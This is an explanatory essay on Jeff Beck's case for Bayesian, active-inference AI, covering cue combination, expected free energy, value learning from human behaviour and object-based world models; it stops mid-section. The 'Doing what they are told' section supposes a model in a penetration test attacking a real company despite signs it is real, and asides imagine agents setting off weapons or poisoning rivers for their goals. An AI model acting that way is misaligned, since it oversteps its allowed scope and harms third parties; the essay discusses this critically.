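# Jeff Beck's case for building AI as Bayesian active-inference agents

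## Who is Jeff Beck, and why does he think intelligence is Bayesian?

Jeff Beck is a mathematician turned computational neuroscientist and a co-founder of Noumenal Labs, a small company that works on AI for robots. He argues that a machine meant to think as people do must have explicit probabilistic models of the physical world, track its own uncertainty, and keep learning after it is deployed. He favors active inference, a framework developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that treats perception, learning and action as probabilistic inference. Developers build most current AI differently, by training one very large neural network on a great deal of data and often then adjusting it to score well against a reward. Beck thinks this approach has produced impressive tools but leaves out much of what a human-like mind needs.

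He has made the case mostly in conversation with Tim Scarfe, who hosts the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). The first interview, *DR. JEFF BECK - THE BAYESIAN BRAIN*, came out on 16 October 2023. A second followed in April 2025, much of it about language and the difficulty of giving machines human values. Two more came out soon after each other, *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* on 31 December 2025 and *Dr. Jeff Beck: Agency and Energy Based Models* on 25 January 2026. The podcast feed lists the last one as *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?*

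### From solid flames to robots

Beck earned his PhD in mathematics at Northwestern University, where he studied pattern formation and complex systems, particularly combustion synthesis. In the December 2025 interview, he explained this as the burning of things that never turn to gas. He and V. A. Volpert published a model of the microstructure of solid flames in 2003. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which describes a way to find objects in raw data by their boundaries, cites that paper. Between the two papers, Beck moved into neuroscience and worked with Alexandre Pouget, Peter Latham and Wei Ji Ma on how groups of nerve cells could represent probabilities.

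By February 2025 Beck was affiliated with both Duke University's neurobiology department and the company Noumenal Labs, according to *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the last author. The paper describes the goal of the field as machine intelligence that augments people's understanding of the world and their ability to act in it. Capital Factory, a start-up investor, says in its undated profile *Noumenal Labs* that the company is in Dallas, has raised $1.4 million, and is building an autonomous system to manage vegetation on Texas solar farms. Patrick Huembeli, a physicist who joined as a founding research engineer in 2025, lists the job as current in his own undated profile and describes it as building "thermodynamic brains for robots". Beck still spoke of the modelling work as "we" at the end of 2025, but his exact position in December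 2026 is uncertain.

### Hypotheses, models and rewards

Bayesian inference is a rule for updating beliefs. You start with some hypotheses and a probability for each, called the prior. When data arrive, you multiply each probability by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the data, then rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

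The result, the posterior, serves as the prior for the next piece of data.

The rule needs $P(d\mid h)$, which comes from a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes in the world produce what an observer sees. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of object recognition, where the generative model specifies how to produce an image from the identities of the objects in a scene. Perception then has to reverse this process and infer the objects from the image.

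Function approximation, Beck's usual description of deep learning, needs no such account. A network takes in $x$ and puts out $y$, and training adjusts its internal weights until the outputs match the examples. As Beck puts it in the January 2026 interview, any mapping from $x$ to $y$ is a candidate and the job is to find out which one it is. (Such a network may well deal in probabilities. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next word. What it need not have is an explicit probability for each explanation of what is going on in the world.)

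A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome, and a reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The rule is obvious in chess or Go, where you either win or lose, but for most of life, Beck says, somebody has to make up the numbers.

### The scientific method as an algorithm

Beck has two reasons for his Bayesian view. The first concerns how anyone ought to reason. In the December 2025 interview, he traces it to a talk by the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani on the Dirichlet process, a prior for sorting data into groups when nobody knows how many groups there are. Beck recalls thinking that this algorithm summed up how science works, where you check whether new data resemble the old, group them together if they do, and build and test theories as you go.

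For example, suppose a naturalist has sorted nine beetles into two species, six in the first and three in the second. Under a standard setting of the Dirichlet process, the tenth beetle has a prior probability of 0.6 of belonging to the first species, 0.3 to the second, and 0.1 to a new one. The naturalist then finds that the beetle is far too big for either known species. Suppose each known species gives a beetle of that size a likelihood of 0.001, while a new species, averaged over everything it might look like, gives 0.05. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.005, so after rescaling, the new species has about 85% of the probability. If the beetle had been an ordinary size for the first species, with a likelihood of 0.2, that species would have had about 96% of the probability, and the naturalist would have had no reason to add a new one.

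So the same arithmetic applies both to fitting a theory and to recognizing when a new one is needed, and every conclusion comes with a degree of confidence. Beck calls the approach "the only right way to think about how the world works", but the example doesn't support a claim that strong. The calculation depends on the prior, the likelihoods, and the choice to measure size, and scientists use a good deal of intuition about all three. Even if Beck is right, his claim is about ideal reasoning, and brains might do something else entirely.

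### Weighing sight against sound

For the brain, Beck says he relied on other people's behavioural experiments, in particular on cue combination. Suppose a bird calls from a bush. Sight puts it 10 degrees to the right, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Hearing puts it at 16 degrees, with a standard deviation of 4. If the two errors are independent and bell-shaped, and the observer had no prior expectation, Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves together. Each cue then gets a weight proportional to its precision, which is one divided by the variance:

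$$w_{\text{sight}}=\frac{1/2^2}{1/2^2+1/4^2}=\frac{0.25}{0.3125}=0.8,\qquad w_{\text{hearing}}=0.2$$

The best estimate is $0.8\times 10+0.2\times 16=11.2$ degrees. Its variance is $1/0.3125=3.2$, so its standard deviation is about 1.8 degrees, smaller than for either cue alone. A plain average would give 13 degrees with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so an observer would do better to ignore the sound than to average the two cues.

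Experimenters can measure how much a person's answers scatter with each cue alone, work out the ideal weights, and then present both cues with a slight conflict between them. Where the person's answer falls between the two cues shows which weights they used. The important detail for Beck is that people's weights change with the cues' reliability, even when it varies unpredictably from one trial to the next. A fixed habit of trusting eyes over ears couldn't produce this result, so the person has to register how reliable each cue is on each trial.

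Beck qualifies the finding himself. He says people are only "relatively" optimal, because they lose some information between the computer screen and the brain, and he limits the claim to low-level sensory and motor tasks. He also says only that the system behaves *as if* it had combined the cues optimally, which leaves open how it does so. A network trained on enough examples could learn to rely more on the sound whenever the picture looks blurred, without representing a probability for anything. Beck makes the same point about planning in the January 2026 interview, where he says nobody can be sure from behaviour alone whether a system is planning or carrying out a very sophisticated input-output mapping. There, he prefers whichever description needs fewer parameters. By that standard the Bayesian account of cue combination does very well, since it predicts the weights from two measured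 variances. This is a good argument for the Bayesian description as a theory, but a weaker argument that the machinery inside is Bayesian.

### How neurons could carry an error bar

Beck studied how neurons could carry out Bayesian inference. A neuron usually fires a different number of times when the same stimulus is repeated. In *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* (2006), Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget proposed a way for such variable neurons to represent a whole probability distribution. Echeveste and Lengyel (2018), in *The redemption of noise*, credit the theory with recasting this variability, once seen as a nuisance, as a vital part of how the brain encodes probabilities.

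In outline it works like this. Each neuron $i$ has a preferred direction $s_i$, and its average firing falls off in a bell shape of width $\sigma_t$ as the true direction $s$ moves away. Suppose the spike counts $r_i$ vary independently in the way statisticians call Poisson, and the preferred directions cover the space evenly. Then, with a flat prior, the posterior over $s$ is a bell curve with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sum_i r_i},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sum_i r_i}$$

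The location of the activity gives the estimate, and the total number of spikes gives the confidence. To combine two cues, a third population only has to add up the spikes from the first two. In the bird example, suppose the tuning curves are about 18 degrees wide ($\sigma_t^2=320$). A visual population that fires 80 spikes centred on 10 degrees has a variance of $320/80=4$, and an auditory population that fires 20 spikes centred on 16 degrees has a variance of $320/20=16$. Together they make 100 spikes centred on 11.2 degrees, with a variance of 3.2. Bayes' rule gives the same estimate and variance, and no neuron has to compute a weight to reach them.

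This elegant result removes the worry that neurons are too noisy or too simple to compute with probabilities. It shows that a brain could work this way, but not that brains actually do. Adding up spikes is enough here only because cue combination is such an easy problem.

### When people are far from optimal

People's judgements look less optimal on harder problems. People are known to make near-optimal sensorimotor judgements but to show systematic biases in more cognitive ones. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, studied this pattern in six experiments that asked people to judge the average orientation of an array of striped patches. They argue that people allow for noise in what they see but not for the noise they add later, when they combine discordant pieces of evidence. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014),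 in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, report that people cope well when the prior is a simple bell curve, but take much longer to train and seem to perform suboptimally when it is skewed or has two peaks.

Beck had an answer to this kind of result before either study appeared. In 2012, he and his colleagues argued that most of the variability in complex behaviour comes from inference with the wrong model, and much less from random noise in the brain. They imagine a politician with two weekly polls, one of 900 people and one of 100. The right combination weights them 0.9 and 0.1, but a politician who assumes the samples are equal takes the plain average. If true approval is 60%, this raises the standard deviation of the weekly estimate from about 1.5 points to about 2.6. The extra variation comes from the politician's false belief about the sample sizes, with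 no noise added.

In one simulation, Beck and colleagues compared two units that had to tell whether a striped patch tilted left or right. One used a filter matched to the stripes, and the other used a filter built for stripes half as wide. The mismatched unit's responses varied 54 times as much. In a simulated network that gave too much weight to the less reliable cue, adding neurons did not help.

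They also argued that brains cannot avoid this. The true generative model is usually too complicated to know. For example, if you had never learned that cars can be convertibles, you would not know what to make of the first one you saw. Even a known model can be too slow to invert. Smells mix in a simple, additive way, yet the time needed to work out exactly which odours are present grows exponentially with the number of odours that matter. So people should come close to optimal on simple tasks and fall well short on complex ones, which is roughly what the later experiments found. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) likewise reported that Valentin Wyart, Jan Drugowitsch and two co-authors had traced most behavioural variability to mental inference, whereas earlier work had attributed it to sensory noise or random choice.

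This defence makes the idea hard to disprove, because good performance can be taken as evidence that the brain is Bayesian, and bad performance as evidence that it is Bayesian with a poor model. Beck and colleagues offer some tests. For example, they predict that people will be much less certain about the speed of moving dots than about the speed of moving striped patches that carry the same information, because the visual system suits stripes better. Internal noise alone should not produce this difference. Such predictions can fail, but each tests the account on only one task. The general thesis that the brain approximates Bayesian inference looks more like a research programme than a single hypothesis.

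### The argument in steps

Beck has never laid his case out as a formal argument. Put together from the interviews, it runs roughly as follows. Three premises concern reasoning and the brain:

1. Bayesian inference is the right way to learn from evidence.
2. People and animals weigh evidence by its reliability, as Bayesian inference requires, at least in simple sensory and motor tasks.
3. The brain therefore performs approximate Bayesian inference, using models of a world of physical objects and their relations.

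Three more concern AI:

4. Current systems are mainly function approximators. They hold their picture of the world implicitly, and their developers switch learning off at deployment.
5. An AI that thinks as people do needs what the brain has: explicit models of objects, a record of its own uncertainty, and continual learning.
6. New mathematical tools now make approximate Bayesian inference feasible at large scale.

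He concludes that engineers should build such systems, with active inference to govern how they act.

Beck's argument depends most on the step from the third premise to the fifth. He often states it as a conditional, saying that *if* you want an AI that thinks like us, you should give it models structured like ours. That is fairly safe, and it allows for machines that think differently and still do the job. At other times he goes further and says that function approximation alone will not be enough, which no experiment on human perception can establish. His own 2012 paper gives reason for caution. In it, Beck and colleagues remarked that people were still extraordinarily better than computers at recognising images, and attributed the gap to the quality of the inference algorithms. Over the next few years, deep networks closed much of that gap using function approximation.

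The conditional version also fits Beck's dislike of the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In the December 2025 interview he uses the term, then immediately says he doesn't like it and doesn't intend to use it very often. He has called it a misnomer, and says people really want "collective specialized intelligences", meaning many systems that are each good at something and can combine when a problem needs more than one of them. He thinks of the brain similarly, as a set of specialised regions that became far more capable once they could exchange information.

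## How does an active-inference agent choose what to do, and how does that differ from maximising reward?

An agent can use Bayes' rule to work out where a calling bird probably is, but not to decide whether to walk over and look. In active inference, the agent decides by scoring possible plans, called policies. For each policy, it uses its generative model to predict what it would observe, then compares the prediction with a distribution over what it would prefer to observe. The score is usually the expected free energy.

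Beck seldom uses that name. He talks about surprise, which is the negative log of the probability a model assigned to what happened, and about free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. In the January 2026 episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, he describes free energy as ordinary energy with an extra entropy term that acts as a regulariser (a penalty that stops a model from fitting its data too closely). The formula for scoring plans comes from the wider literature.

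### Scoring a plan

Write $\pi$ for a plan, $o$ for an observation and $s$ for the hidden state of the world. The expected free energy is

$$G(\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(o)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H(p(o\mid s))\big]$$

Here $q(o\mid\pi)$ is what the agent predicts it will observe and $p(o)$ is what it prefers to observe. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they match. Researchers call this part the risk. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The remaining part, the ambiguity, is how unsure the agent would still be about its observation if it knew the true state. Lower scores are better.

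Expanding the divergence gives the same quantity in another form:

$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\Big(H[q(o\mid\pi)]-\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}[H(p(o\mid s))]\Big)}_{\text{expected information gain}}-\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln p(o)]$$

So a plan scores well if it should teach the agent something about the world, or bring observations it prefers, or both.

Suppose a robot meets an object that is equally likely to be a cat or a box, and it has no preference between the readings "cat" and "box". It can take a careful look that is right 90% of the time, or a glance that is no better than a coin toss. Either way, it expects each reading half the time, which matches its preferences, so the risk is zero. The ambiguity is $-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325$ nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural) for the careful look and $\ln 2=0.693$ nats for the glance, so the robot takes the careful look.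 In the other form, both options have an expected log preference of $-0.693$, but the careful look gains 0.368 nats of information and the glance gains none.

The robot would still choose the careful look if it led to somewhat less preferred observations, as long as the expected log preference fell by less than those 0.368 nats.

In Beck's version of this example, a robot comes across a beach ball for the first time. He wants it to poke the ball and see what happens, as a child would. But he also sees a danger, because the most informative experiment might be to kick the ball as hard as possible. He jokes that an AI running a laboratory might decide to set off a nuclear weapon. Nothing in the information-gain term rules out such experiments, so the agent's preferences have to rule them out.

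### What a reward maximiser would do

A reward maximiser that plans only one step ahead has no reason to look at the object, but one that plans two steps ahead often does, even without a curiosity term. Suppose the robot can push through, which earns 1 if the object is a box and loses 4 if it is a cat, or take a detour, which earns 0. Without looking, pushing through is worth $0.5\times1-0.5\times4=-1.5$, so the robot takes the detour. If a careful look indicates a box, pushing through is worth $0.9\times1-0.1\times4=0.5$. This happens half the time, so looking is worth 0.25, and the robot should look whenever doing so reduces its reward by less than that.

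The two agents choose differently when information can't change the decision. If the look is only 60% accurate, pushing through isn't worth the risk even after a reading of "box", so the reward maximiser won't give up any reward to look. The expected free energy of that look is 0.673, slightly better than 0.693, so the active-inference agent prefers it. This habit is wasteful if the robot will only ever do one job, but it could be valuable if the robot later has to do jobs that nobody has thought of yet.

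They also differ in how they treat a preference. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) turn rewards into preferences using a standard recipe, $p(o)\propto e^{R(o)}$, where $R$ is the reward. They show that minimising $-\mathbb{E}[\ln p(o)]$ is then the same as maximising expected reward. Minimising the risk term differs from this because it also favours variety.

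Suppose a household leaves its kitchen door open on 70% of days, and a robot treats those frequencies as its preferences. A reward maximiser that uses $\ln p(o)$ as its reward leaves the door open every day, since "open" has the higher reward. An agent that minimises risk copies the household, because its risk is zero if it leaves the door open on 70% of days and $\ln(1/0.7)=0.357$ if it leaves it open every day. Beck's proposal for safe AI depends on this difference.

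### Is curiosity derived or added?

Advocates of active inference often present curiosity as a consequence of the free energy principle (FEP), the mathematical claim that one can describe anything that persists as if it minimised a bound on surprise. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy now must also expect to minimise it later, and that because it can't know its future observations, it has to minimise an expected value.

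Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, found a gap in this argument. They took the ordinary free energy, moved it to a future time and averaged it over predicted observations. Information gain appears in the result with the opposite sign, so an agent minimising that result would, other things equal, try to learn as little as possible. In perception, free energy penalises an agent for moving its beliefs far from where they started, which guards against reading too much into one observation. Applied to the future, the same penalty discourages exploration. To get the expected free energy, you have to subtract the information gain from the averaged free energy, so the curiosity is there "by construction".

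They do not object to the formula as a tool, but they offer a replacement, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF). FEEF measures the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants, over states and observations together. It rewards the same information gain and also favours states whose observations are harder to predict.

Two attempts to close the gap appeared in 2026. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) recover the expected free energy, plus a complexity term, from ordinary free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. Nuijten and colleagues then rewrite these priors as explicit entropy terms, and attribute everything distinctive about active inference to the choice of those terms. So planning and perception can share one mathematical form, but someone still has to choose the terms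 that make the agent curious. I think the original criticism still holds in a weaker form. The formula is coherent, but the FEP alone doesn't force anyone to use it.

A more modest defence of expected free energy works better. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents it as combining Bayesian decision theory, which is about acting well on what you know, with optimal experimental design, which is about choosing what to find out. Both aims are good reasons to use the formula, whatever its origin.

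### Beck's concession

The mathematics overlaps so much that active-inference and reward-maximising agents may not be two different kinds of agent, and Beck largely concedes this. *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page, includes three comments from his debate about the FEP with Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain. In one, Beck writes that when agents see only part of the state of the world, FEP agents and reinforcement-learning agents "can be mapped one onto the other", given a suitable reward function and inference algorithm. He calls the two frameworks more or less equal in expressive power.

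A fixed reward for each observation can't reproduce information gain, because information gain depends on what the agent already believes. The agent learns less from a second look at the cat than from the first. The reward therefore has to depend on the agent's beliefs or its history.

On Beck's account, the two approaches differ in what a designer has to supply. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function and a way of forming beliefs, whereas the FEP description needs only the long-run joint distribution of the agent's actions and observations, $p(o,a)$. He therefore recommends reinforcement learning when you know the reward and how the world works, and a version that seeks information when you know the reward but not the world. When you know the world and can watch somebody act, but don't know their reward, he recommends maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a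 reward from behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. He thinks the FEP is worth using when you know neither the reward nor the world and have only the behaviour.

That claim is narrower than the one in his interviews. It gives no reason to think an active-inference agent would be more capable than a reinforcement-learning agent with a good world model.

### Why actions don't reveal values

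Behaviour is poor evidence about what somebody wants, because it also depends on what they believe. Two people might both carry an umbrella for different reasons. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and would hate getting wet, a loss of 10. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance and would mind less, a loss of 4. Each expects to lose 2 by leaving the umbrella at home, so if carrying it is a loss of 1, both carry it. Someone who sees only the umbrellas can't tell whether a person thinks rain is likely or hates getting wet.

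In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (2025), Beck says it is mathematically impossible to separate belief from value by observing actions alone. Separating them requires a further assumption. If a forecaster announced a 15% chance of rain and both people believed it, Anna would expect to lose 1.5 without the umbrella and would take it, while Ben would expect to lose 0.6 and would leave it. This separates belief from value, but only because we assumed that both people believed the forecast. Inverse reinforcement learning makes a stronger assumption, that people form their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Beck does not find this credible, and in the same discussion he calls the brain "massively suboptimal".

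People get round the problem by talking. They ask each other why they favour a course of action and compare facts until each understands how the other forms beliefs. Any remaining disagreement is about values. Beck would like AI systems to learn human values in a similar way. But in the same interview he calls self-report the least reliable data in psychology, because people's explanations of their choices often contradict the best models of what they did. He doesn't say how an AI should decide which explanations to trust.

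### Copy people, then change a little

Beck objects that people make up the numbers in hand-written rewards. Most people would want a self-driving car to hit a squirrel rather than a cat, so an engineer might set the penalties at 10 for the squirrel and 50 for the cat, but nothing justifies those figures over others. Writing preferences as probabilities doesn't solve this unless the numbers come from data. Under the exponential recipe, the same two penalties make hitting the squirrel $e^{40}$ times as "preferred" as hitting the cat, which is just as arbitrary.

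He proposes to get them as follows:

1. Observe people and estimate the current distribution of their actions and outcomes, including facts such as how many go hungry.
2. Train an agent to reproduce that distribution, so that on average it does no better or worse than people do now.
3. Shift the distribution of outcomes slightly in the direction you want.
4. Check the consequences before shifting it again.

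In the LessWrong version, Beck would use the FEEF for training and hold the distribution of actions fixed while the outcomes change. An aid agency could do something like this by sending the same number of trucks to different towns. Beck admits that some outcomes will be out of reach.

This is safer than an order to end hunger, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that in the data 90% of people are fed and 10% are hungry, and that the model puts the probability of the system killing a person at one in a million. Judged by risk alone, a plan that feeds everyone scores $\ln(1/0.9)=0.105$. A plan that kills everyone would also end hunger, but it scores $\ln(10^6)=13.8$. Lower scores are better, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid killing people even without an explicit rule against it.

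This protection covers only what the designers measured. If they recorded hunger but not the state of rivers, the agent could poison the rivers without penalty. Copying human behaviour also means copying its cruelties and mistakes until somebody changes them. Checking the consequences is much harder when harms take ten years to appear than when they appear within a week. Still, I would rather have a machine that starts from roughly what people do now than one that starts from a goal stated as a slogan.

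### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes has criticised both the FEP and Beck's proposal. He argues that the FEP is a tautology, true by definition of anything that keeps itself intact, so it can't tell us how a brain works or how to build one. Beck agrees that the FEP is a tautology, but replies that its advocates want a definition and that definitions matter. He points out that mathematicians thought it obvious that any property defines a set until Russell's paradox showed that this leads to contradictions, and says our everyday notion of a belief might have a similar flaw. Byrnes answers that if he understands a robot's algorithm, he can predict what it will do without defining "belief".

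Byrnes has the stronger argument on engineering. Beck himself writes that the FEP seems to add very little to reinforcement learning, because FEP advocates are "really not interested in designing better agents". But the perturbation proposal depends on good data on human behaviour, not on the FEP being informative, and Byrnes's replies on Beck's page question whether anyone could collect that data.

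Byrnes points out that most human actions are invisible, such as recalling a memory or deciding what to think about. Even a visible movement may be deliberate or caused by a gust of wind. New inventions are also a problem, because they lie outside any record of what people have done. As in the hunger calculation, if a cure for a disease has never occurred in the data, the model may give it a probability of one in a million, and the agent will avoid it as firmly as the massacre. Small shifts could make some new outcomes attainable, but somebody has to know which direction to shift in. The proposal therefore suits a machine that runs a food programme better than one that does original science.

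Byrnes also wants beliefs and desires kept apart, since a mind that mixes them is prone to wishful thinking. The formula for expected free energy separates them, with predictions in $q$ and preferences in $p$. Millidge and colleagues likewise recommend a truthful model alongside a separate, biased copy that represents what the agent wants. But wishful thinking is a real risk in simpler schemes that multiply preferences into the agent's model and then infer which action the agent took.

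Suppose a safe action always earns a reward of 1, and a gamble has a 10% chance of earning 5 and otherwise earns nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.5 on average. But the agent gives the safe action a weight of $e^1=2.7$ and the gamble a weight of $0.1\times e^5+0.9=15.7$, so it gambles about 85% of the time, as if it could count on being lucky. Nuijten and colleagues add a correction for this fault, and in their small grid-world tests, planning worked best with both the correction and the curiosity terms.

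*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* says that none of Byrnes's arguments is both valid and strong, but it raises a different doubt about active inference, that real minds may not fit all their beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities. Beck answered Byrnes's early questions with the mapping between active-inference and reward-maximising agents. As of November 2025, his page showed no answer to the objections about invisible actions and new inventions.

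### Doing what they are told

Beck worries more about malicious people than malicious machines. In the January 2026 interview, he says algorithms "simply do what they are told", and that we will probably be all right as long as we specify and understand the objective. He also expects developers to release new systems into restricted settings and watch them closely.

An objective that everyone understands can still cause trouble. For example, testers might ask a model to break into a practice network and tell it that everything it can reach is simulated. If someone has set up the test wrongly and the model is connected to the internet, it could break into a real company and carry on despite several signs that the company is real.

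This imaginary model has loosely done what it was told, since the testers asked it to attack something, but nobody asked it to attack a real company. Beck's point about belief and value applies here, because we can't tell from the break-in alone whether the model wrongly believed it was in a simulation, or suspected it wasn't and didn't care enough to stop. A better record of its own uncertainty would help in the first case, but in the second the model would need different values, and the restricted setting that Beck relies on would already have failed.

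## What would Beck build instead of one large trained network?

A machine needs a model of the world to keep a useful record of its own uncertainty. Beck thinks today's large networks contain such a model, but in a form that people can't easily inspect, reuse or extend. He would instead build thousands of small models of physical objects, which a robot could load, combine and revise as needed.

### How function approximation won

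In the December 2025 Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Beck attributes the AI boom mainly to automatic differentiation and scale. Training a network means nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error, which requires the derivative of the error with respect to every weight. Researchers used to work out learning rules by hand for each new design. Automatic differentiation software now computes the derivatives for almost any design they can write as a program, which makes new ideas easier to try. Beck recalls that when he was young, people dismissed backpropagation, the standard way of computing these derivatives, because brains don't use it and because the derivatives tended to shrink toward zero in deep networks. Experimenters found ways around the shrinking, and he doubts that anyone would have found them by playing with equations.

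Beck gives the transformer, the network design behind most language models, less credit than many people would. His counterexample is Mamba, a traditional kind of state-space model that its developers made very large and that does much of what transformers do. This is decent evidence that the transformer wasn't necessary, but one successful alternative doesn't show that any design would have worked.

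Beck thinks the result was a set of very good function approximators. A transformer repeatedly relates every word in a document to every other word, and vision models do much the same with pixels. Beck accepts that these systems must have some implicit model of larger objects, because they work. But nobody can point to the part of the network that models a chair, and the network's dense connections don't match the sparse ones in the world.

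### A wing and a jet engine

Beck argues that how a network stores its knowledge matters for invention, even if its predictions are good. An engineer who knows how a wing produces lift and how a jet engine produces thrust can combine them to make an aeroplane, even if nobody has ever seen one. To do this, the engineer needs to understand each part separately and know how parts connect. Beck says a purely predictive model can at best rework old solutions for new purposes.

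The aeroplane example doesn't show that separate models are necessary. Inventors need knowledge of parts, but a single network could hold that knowledge in overlapping weights and still combine the parts on request. The better argument for separate models is practical, since an engineer can test the model of a wing, replace it, or add a new kind of wing without retraining everything else.

### Thousands of small models

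Ramstead and colleagues describe the design in the Noumenal Labs white paper. They propose building machine intelligence from simple physical models instead of artificial neurons. Each object in a scene has a type and a current state, which includes its position, velocity, shape, color and texture. One model can cover all books, with size and color left as variables.

Beck prefers to train these models in different places. A system might learn about books in houses and benches in parks, then predict what happens when somebody leaves a book on a bench. But a library of 1,000 object types has 499,500 pairs of different types, and most of those pairs will never appear together in the data. In physics, forces describe how such pairs interact. The book presses down on whatever is under it and the bench pushes back on whatever is on top, so neither object's model needs to include the other object.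 Beck wants the system to learn a more general version of forces from observation, with every object restricted to the same set of interaction types.

For each type of interaction, a graph records which objects are currently affecting each other in that way. Most pairs of objects are not connected in these graphs. A kitchen with 100 objects has 4,950 pairs, but if each object touches about three others, the contact graph has only about 150 connections.

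To predict what happens next, the robot would load only the models relevant to the scene (Beck suggests 10,000 or so) and run them forward, much as a video game engine does. But game engines are built to look plausible, and they can simulate collisions badly. Ramstead and colleagues note that a ball wedged between a foot and the floor may shoot off at an absurd speed. They expect forces learned from real data to smooth out such glitches. That seems reasonable for a football, but some real collisions are abrupt, and a model that smooths those too will predict them incorrectly.

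The system would also track its uncertainty about interactions it hasn't seen. Suppose a robot has only ever seen a vase standing on a shelf. The shelf pushes up as hard as the vase presses down, whatever the vase weighs, so the robot should stay unsure about the weight. Now a 5 kg bowling ball rolls into the vase at 2 metres per second and slows to 1.5, while the vase slides away at 2.5. Ignoring friction, the vase has a mass of $5\times0.5/2.5=1$ kg. The robot can update its model of the vase immediately, whereas most current systems no longer learn once deployed.

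Beck contrasts this with teaching robots to copy recorded human movements, which he thinks leaves them unable to cope with unfamiliar tasks. His company still collects such recordings. Capital Factory describes the company's plan as turning teleoperation, in which people control robots remotely, into training data. This is compatible with Beck's criticism, because a recording of somebody moving a box also shows how the box responds to a push. How useful the recordings are to Beck depends on whether the company uses them to learn how objects behave or only to copy people's movements.

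### The cat in the warehouse

Beck borrows his main example from a colleague. A robot that runs a warehouse has models of boxes, forklifts and workers, and then a cat walks in.

The robot constantly compares what it sees with what its models predicted. Suppose the models usually assign a probability of about one in ten to what the camera shows next, which is a surprise of 2.3 nats. When the robot sees the cat, its best model assigns a probability of one in a million, and the surprise rises to 13.8 nats. The robot stops, so it doesn't run over the cat, and sends a picture to a server that holds a huge bank of models. The server sends back seven or eight candidate models, mostly for kinds of cat and perhaps one for a dog.

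The robot then watches the animal and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two candidates, cat and dog, and they start out equally likely. The animal trots across the floor, which has a probability of 0.2 under the cat model and 0.3 under the dog model, so the probability of "dog" rises to 60%. Then it jumps onto a shelf at head height, which has a probability of 0.1 for a cat and 0.002 for a dog. Multiplying the two probabilities for each model gives 0.02 for cat and 0.0006 for dog, so "cat" now has a probability of about 97%. The robot keeps the cat model and returns the dog model.

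This saves a lot of memory, since the robot stores only the models its own warehouse requires. But the method depends on the surprise signal, which measures a mismatch and not its cause. Dirt on the lens could produce the same jump in surprise, and the robot would then need a model of a dirty lens from the bank, not more animal models. Failing to detect something new is more dangerous. If the cat is asleep in an open box and the box model predicts nearly everything in the picture, surprise hardly rises, and the robot picks up the box with the cat inside.

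Sometimes the bank will have no good match. In the January 2026 Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Beck says the system should then create a new object to explain what it sees, as the naturalist added a new species for the oversized beetle.

### Finding objects without labels

Before it can have a model for each object, the system has to know what the objects are. Beck doesn't want people to mark them out by hand. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, he and Maxwell Ramstead look for objects by their Markov blankets, the boundary variables through which an object and its surroundings influence each other. Write $z$ for the inside, $b$ for the boundary and $s$ for the surroundings. Then

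$$p(s,z\mid b)=p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b)$$

where each letter stands for a whole history over time. If you knew everything that had ever crossed the walls and door of a fridge, looking inside would tell you nothing more about the kitchen.

Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way, whatever goes on inside. A large opaque network that responded to everything exactly as an object-based machine did would therefore be the same type of object as that machine. So Beck can't use this definition to justify preferring explicit models. He has to show that explicit models learn faster, adapt better or are easier to understand.

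There are far too many Markov blankets. Any stretch of a fuse has one, whether or not a flame is near it. Much earlier work kept only blankets that stay attached to the same matter, but that rules out the flame, which burns through one bit of fuse after another. Beck and Ramstead let the boundary move and choose the division that gives the simplest account of the whole system.

Their algorithm gives every small element, such as one point on the fuse, a label at each moment: environment, boundary or object. An element can't go from object to environment without first being part of the boundary. A few large-scale variables summarise each of the three parts, and they change from one step to the next according to

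$$\begin{pmatrix}s'\\b'\\z'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{ss}&A_{sb}&0\\A_{bs}&A_{bb}&A_{bz}\\0&A_{zb}&A_{zz}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\b\\z\end{pmatrix}+\text{constant}+\text{noise}$$

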